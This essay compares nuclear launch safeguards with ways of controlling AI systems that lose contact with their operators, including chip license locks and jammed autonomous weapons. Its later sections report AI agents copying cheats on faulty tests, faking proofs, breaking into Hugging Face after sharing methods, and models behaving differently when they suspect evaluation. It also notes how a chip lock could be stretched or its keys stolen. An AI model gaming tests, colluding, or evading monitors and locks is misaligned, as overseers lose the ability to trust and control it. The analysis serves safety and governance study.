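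A letter that tells the commander to fire is a form of predelegation to an officer far junior to the commanders Eisenhower had in mind. A lock that needed a code from London would make the letter useless. The Royal Navy could seal a code in the envelope with the letter, but a crew willing to launch without permission would probably be willing to open the envelope too.

Gower attributed the policy to Britain's size. A small country is vulnerable to an overwhelming strike, which an enemy might hope would kill the prime minister and any deputies and wreck enough of the communications system that no order could get out. If the submarine had a lock, such an attack could disarm Britain completely. Because the submarine has none, the enemy can't rule out that the prime minister has ordered retaliation, even if the letter tells the commander to do nothing.

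This is the argument about tempting an enemy to cut the communications links. It is stronger for Britain than it was for the United States, because a British commander who followed the instructions in his letter and fired would be obeying his government. The United States also needs the argument less. It is a much larger country with more transmitters and more submarines at sea, and it also has bombers and land-based missiles, so an enemy would find it much harder to silence everything at once.

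The drawback is that Britain still relies on its crews, as the US Navy used to. According to the UK Defence Journal, a commander with his crew's support could launch without any code from the chain of command. Procedures make this less likely. Two officers, neither of them the commander, authenticate a firing message and decode it with two separate sets of cryptography. Exercises use entirely different encryption and dummy information, so nobody can mistake a drill for a real order. In peacetime the missiles have no targets set and the submarine is at several days' notice to fire. But a determined crew could presumably set targets itself from information on board, so the delay would not stop it.

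Gower also reported that the system had never failed to deliver a test firing message in more than fifty years of patrols. He wrote that at least one transmission path would survive even a devastating attack on Britain. The test record, like Weinstein's figures for the American fleet, comes from peacetime, and Gower used to be responsible for the system. If he is right, the main reason for the letters is that everyone with the authority to order a launch might be dead, rather than that the radios might fail.

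### Later reviews

The defense authorization act for 2022 required an independent review of the safety, security and reliability of American nuclear systems, "in a manner similar to" the Kirkpatrick committee's in 1992. There had been no comparable review since then, according to NTI's *The Fail-Safe Review*. NTI had lobbied for a new one since 2020, largely because cyberattacks had created risks that hardly existed in 1992. It also wanted the reviewers to look at mistaken launches after a false warning of attack. A coded lock does nothing to prevent such a launch if the president believes the warning.

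The reviewers finished in 2024 and briefed Congress, according to NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World*. NTI's account does not include their findings, so it does not show whether they re-examined the submarine device or wanted to change it.

British officials do not want such a review of their own. At a meeting in London in October 2024, they told NTI and the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, that Britain has only one nuclear weapon system and already reviews it continuously (NTI, *European Leadership Network–United Kingdom Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue*, 2025). They thought an outside committee might be redundant, but acknowledged that it could in theory check the existing reviewers' work.

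They also pointed out that the United States independently reviews British fail-safe arrangements every year under a 1958 bilateral agreement. American officials therefore examine a Trident force that lacks the kind of lock their own government decided to install. Their opinion of it is not public, and British ministers cannot discuss the review mechanisms even with Parliament.

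## The comparison with AI systems that may lose contact with their operators

Writers on AI safety often draw on nuclear history, but they seem to have almost never used the unlocked missile submarines. They usually cite the lock, or the always/never requirement, which resembles the choice between making an AI system useful and making it safe. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) draws on a different Cold War system, the Soviet Union's Perimeter or "Dead Hand", which is nearly the reverse of a coded lock because it was supposed to guarantee a nuclear launch if the country's leaders were incapacitated.

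The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI* compares AI with a submarine from a film. A Soviet captain turns off the safety features on his torpedoes, and they come back and destroy his own ship. The piece does not discuss launch orders or codes.

The comparison between a submarine without permissive action links and an AI system out of contact is therefore mostly an inference, with little literature to check it against. The underlying distinction between being able to act and being authorized to act is well established for nuclear weapons. Vipin Narang wrote in a 2019 report for the Institute for Security and Technology that all states at some point cede the ability to use nuclear weapons, "irrespective of the authority to do so". An AI system can likewise remain able to do something its operator has forbidden.

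One large difference is that a submarine crew that hears nothing has no launch to carry out, while a drone or an AI agent usually loses contact in the middle of an assigned job. Stopping it has a drawback even when everyone is obedient. Wiesner's answer, that the code can be sent with the order, doesn't help here because the order was given before contact was lost. The nearest nuclear parallel is the British prime minister's letter, which is also written in advance.

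### Locks on computing

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cites permissive action links as a precedent for splitting the "start switch" for risky AI training runs among several parties, who could vote on a run or veto it. The paper calls the idea speculative and says it may be justified only in extreme scenarios.

It describes PALs as systems that need several authorized people to unlock a weapon. But a submarine launch required several people even without a PAL, and a PAL adds the need for a code from outside. The proposal can still have that feature if some of the people with a vote are outside the company that wants to train the model. If a company gave keys only to five of its own employees, training would require several people's agreement, as a submarine launch did, but no outside approval.

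*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a list of research directions, had already suggested something similar. Two institutes that worried about each other's risk-taking would each give the other some control over its own use of a new AI technology. The simplest version was a computer system that runs only after several users have entered passwords.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, worked out how to put a lock into the chips themselves. His design scatters thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across an AI chip. Each one controls a simple operation that the chip cannot do without, such as addition or routing data. A block works as follows:

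1. It generates a random number and sends it to an authorizer, probably through the chip's owner.
2. The authorizer uses a secret key to sign a license for that number and sends it back.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key wired into the chip, and adds a set amount to its usage allowance.
4. Every operation uses up one unit of the allowance. At zero, the block stops working.

An old license doesn't work because it matches an old number. The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so a thief who unplugs a chip loses any allowance that remained. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about half a percent of a chip like Nvidia's H100. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the surrounding circuits.

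The design locks computing in general, whereas the submarine device blocks only one act. A licensed chip would run dangerous and harmless models alike. Petrie leaves licenses for particular models or workloads to future work.

If authorization doesn't arrive, the chip stops when its allowance runs out, even if its owner has done nothing wrong. Petrie chose this design because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips hidden in a shielded room without an internet connection. For legitimate owners who lose their link, he suggests licenses that last for days and backup ways to deliver them, such as by satellite or on a storage device carried in by hand.

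The length of the license sets the balance between the "always" and "never" requirements. If a license covers seven days of normal work, an owner whose link fails just after renewal has a week to repair it, but an AI system that has escaped its operators' control on the same chips also has a week. A one-day license would shorten both periods to a day. The blocks count operations rather than hours, so it seems someone could stretch a license by working slowly. At a tenth of the normal rate, a week's allowance would last ten weeks.

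### Weapons that lose their link

Chips in a data center should rarely lose contact with their operators by accident, but weapons will lose it often because an enemy will jam their radio links.

The argument for letting such weapons keep operating after they lose contact is that an enemy could otherwise stop them by jamming the link. Fox News describes a Navy plan for a fleet of 500 ships, as many as 250 of them uncrewed, spread out so that enemy fire cannot hit many at once. Such a fleet depends heavily on its networks, and if an enemy cut them, autonomy could help sustain work such as surveillance, mine-sweeping and submarine hunting.

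The British make much the same argument for leaving permissive action links off their submarines. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) generalized it in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, arguing that autonomous systems may look more attractive the more a country fears for its ability to retaliate after a nuclear strike. They also warned that operators could lose control of uncrewed nuclear platforms or that hackers could take them over. By their reasoning, a country with hard-to-find missile submarines should have less need to take that risk.

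Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, argues for narrowing a weapon's permissions in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He separates legal authority, which only commanders and operators have, from a weapon's "permission state", the set of actions that its software may carry out without new human input. In his example, a loitering munition (a drone that waits over an area for a target) loses its datalink and can no longer rely on satellite navigation. It correctly narrows its permission to attack, but then the link returns for a few seconds.

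If the software restores full permission at once, the enemy can switch a jammer on and off to influence when the weapon may fire. Oktenli therefore wants the software to reduce permissions immediately and restore them slowly. Recovery should require sustained evidence, independent confirmation, new input from an operator, or a combination of these. A restored permission should lapse if the target track or the software version changes before the weapon fires. He also wants testers to attack the recovery rule to see whether it restores permissions too early.

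He anticipates the objection that an enemy who knows jamming narrows a weapon's permissions will jam continuously and create a sanctuary. He replies that enemies already attack links and sensors, and that full permission only "converts uncertainty into permission" without defeating the jamming. A weapon that has lost permission to attack can still navigate, follow a target, relay data or return to a designated area. A jammed weapon might even keep permission to attack some kinds of target if several of its own sensors agree.

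The reply works well when jamming has spoiled the weapon's information about its target, but less well when jamming has cut only the link to the operator. The sensors then still supply the same information about the target, and only the human decision is missing. If that decision is mandatory, the enemy gains something by jamming, and the other useful tasks only reduce the gain. But a continuous jammer is easier to locate than an intermittent one, as Oktenli implies, so the sanctuary may not last long. Failed drone attacks are also a much smaller loss than a nuclear deterrent that an enemy can switch off, so the British argument is weaker for ordinary weapons.

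A second Modern War Institute article proposes a safeguard closer to the lock the Navy added to its missile submarines in 1997. Before a high-stakes action, the system would wait for a limited time and abort if authorization had not arrived, so it would "fail toward inaction". Safeguards inside the AI model would remain as a first layer. The binding check would be outside the model, preferably in hardware the system does not control, so an adversary could not get past it by persuading the model.

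Current Pentagon policy is less strict than this. Directive 3000.09, as Oktenli describes it, requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon that can't complete an engagement within its limits of time, place and circumstances should end it or get more input from an operator, so if the link is down, it should end the engagement. But a weapon that loses contact and stays within its limits could apparently still attack.

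The rule may have changed. President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026). It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline. The rule's scope was also in dispute. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) complained in July that no one could agree on what "autonomous weapons" meant. The Pentagon was meanwhile preparing an Autonomous Warfare Command, and an internal memo set near-term deadlines for it (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

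### Would the Navy's trust in its crews carry over?

The Navy trusted its crews because it vetted them and because several people could each stop a launch. An admiral quoted in The Day's *Admiral calls to bolster sub commanders' autonomy* gave similar reasons for letting submarines operate without contact, citing planning, training and "the character of the sailors on your ship". He was discussing submarine operations in general, not nuclear launches.

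The nearest thing to vetting for an AI model is testing before release, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) does. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people monitor these systems are weakening. In 96% of runs in one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be under evaluation, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026).

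Sailors also knew when the Navy was screening them. But the Navy kept watching them in their ordinary work for years afterwards, and an act would have been hard to keep up for that long. If a model almost always infers that it might be in a test, its good behavior might depend on that inference. Testers would then learn little about how it would behave when it could confidently conclude that nobody was watching, and losing contact with its operators would give it good reason to conclude this.

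A model can wonder whether it is being tested and behave the same either way, so the 96% figure does not show that this happens. A LessWrong post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses more direct evidence. In 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a judge found signs inside the model that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behavior, or even in which direction. The evidence is a reason to doubt vetting by tests, but it does not show that the models are hiding bad intentions.

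The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* concludes that testing before release cannot be the main way to control AI systems. It calls for staged deployment, live data from systems in use, incident handling and "recurrent authorization", which is permission that someone must keep renewing. This is good advice for systems in contact with their operators. If the link fails, operators no longer receive live data, and only a permission that expires automatically can still constrain the system.

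The Navy's other safeguard was that several people could refuse to launch. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested something related by giving AI agents programming problems with a faulty test that honest code could not pass. The instructions forbade cheating, and the agents could report the fault instead. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated.

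Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of one another's work. Of the agents who could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record copied it.

This matters because the Navy's argument from numbers depends on people refusing independently. Suppose a dangerous act takes five agents, and each would break the rule 4% of the time. If they decide independently, all five break it about once in ten million attempts (0.04^5). If the first still breaks it 4% of the time, but each of the other four follows 94% of the time, all five break it about 3% of the time (0.04 × 0.94^4), roughly 300,000 times as often. The calculation is only illustrative, since Vaid's agents each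 submitted their own code and never had to agree on a joint act. Cheating on a programming test is also a much smaller step than launching a missile. Nor were the decisions of five crew members ever fully independent, since they serve under one captain.

Some results were encouraging for AI crews. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. One cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, but only 12 after one honest warning and 2 after two. Once the record showed the cheat as accepted, however, 82% still cheated after a warning. A designer who wants several AI systems to check one another should probably use different models, including at least one that has resisted this kind of pressure.

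An objector's power to act also matters. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of AI agents working on mathematical proofs, one of which found that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem to make an unproven conjecture trivially true. The platform put every accepted proof into a shared library, where other agents found the fakes while looking for good techniques. The platform then accepted proofs for the remaining 34 problems within 27 minutes. According to the technology site tbreak, about 24% of the agents audited the fakes, warned others, filed complaints or refused to take part. They could not stop the cheating because they had no means of enforcement.

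A submarine officer who objected to a launch could withhold his key, but these agents had nothing to withhold, so their objections did not serve as a safeguard. An arrangement closer to the submarine's would give each agent a key that the others need.

Sometimes there may be no objectors. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, after exchanging methods on a message board. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports no evidence so far that any agent tried to report or stop the others. It adds that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those that found it may have been unusually willing to cheat.

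### Who holds the code

These are all reasons to use a lock, but a lock also gives power to whoever holds the code. With the American submarine device, a crew can still refuse a monstrous order, which is one check on that power.

Replacing the crew with an obedient AI system would remove that check. Horowitz and colleagues note that automation could let a small number of trusted agents keep control of nuclear forces, which might appeal to a regime that fears a coup. An AI system that could refuse orders would restore some of the check, but it might also refuse a proper order, and its operators would have to rely on its judgment as they do on the crew's.

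A human veto can also fail to prevent an automated system's mistake. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* reports that in 2003, during the Iraq war, an automated American missile defense system shot down a British plane, killing both people on board. Its operators had one minute to override it but decided to trust it.

For chips, the danger is that the keys that sign the licenses could be stolen or destroyed. In Petrie's design, a thief could issue unlimited licenses, and destroying every copy of the keys would disable the chips permanently. He suggests distributed backups, different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several independent parties to cooperate to sign a license. He leaves open who those parties should be, but mentions national regulators and countries in an international agreement.

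The number of parties needed to issue a license determines how easily parties can misuse the system or block a license. If any three of five can issue one, three corrupt parties are enough to misuse the system, and blocking a license takes three refusals. If all five must sign, misuse requires all five, but any one of them can shut down everyone's chips by refusing to renew. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* warns that shared control could put "enormous power" in the hands of every party with a veto.
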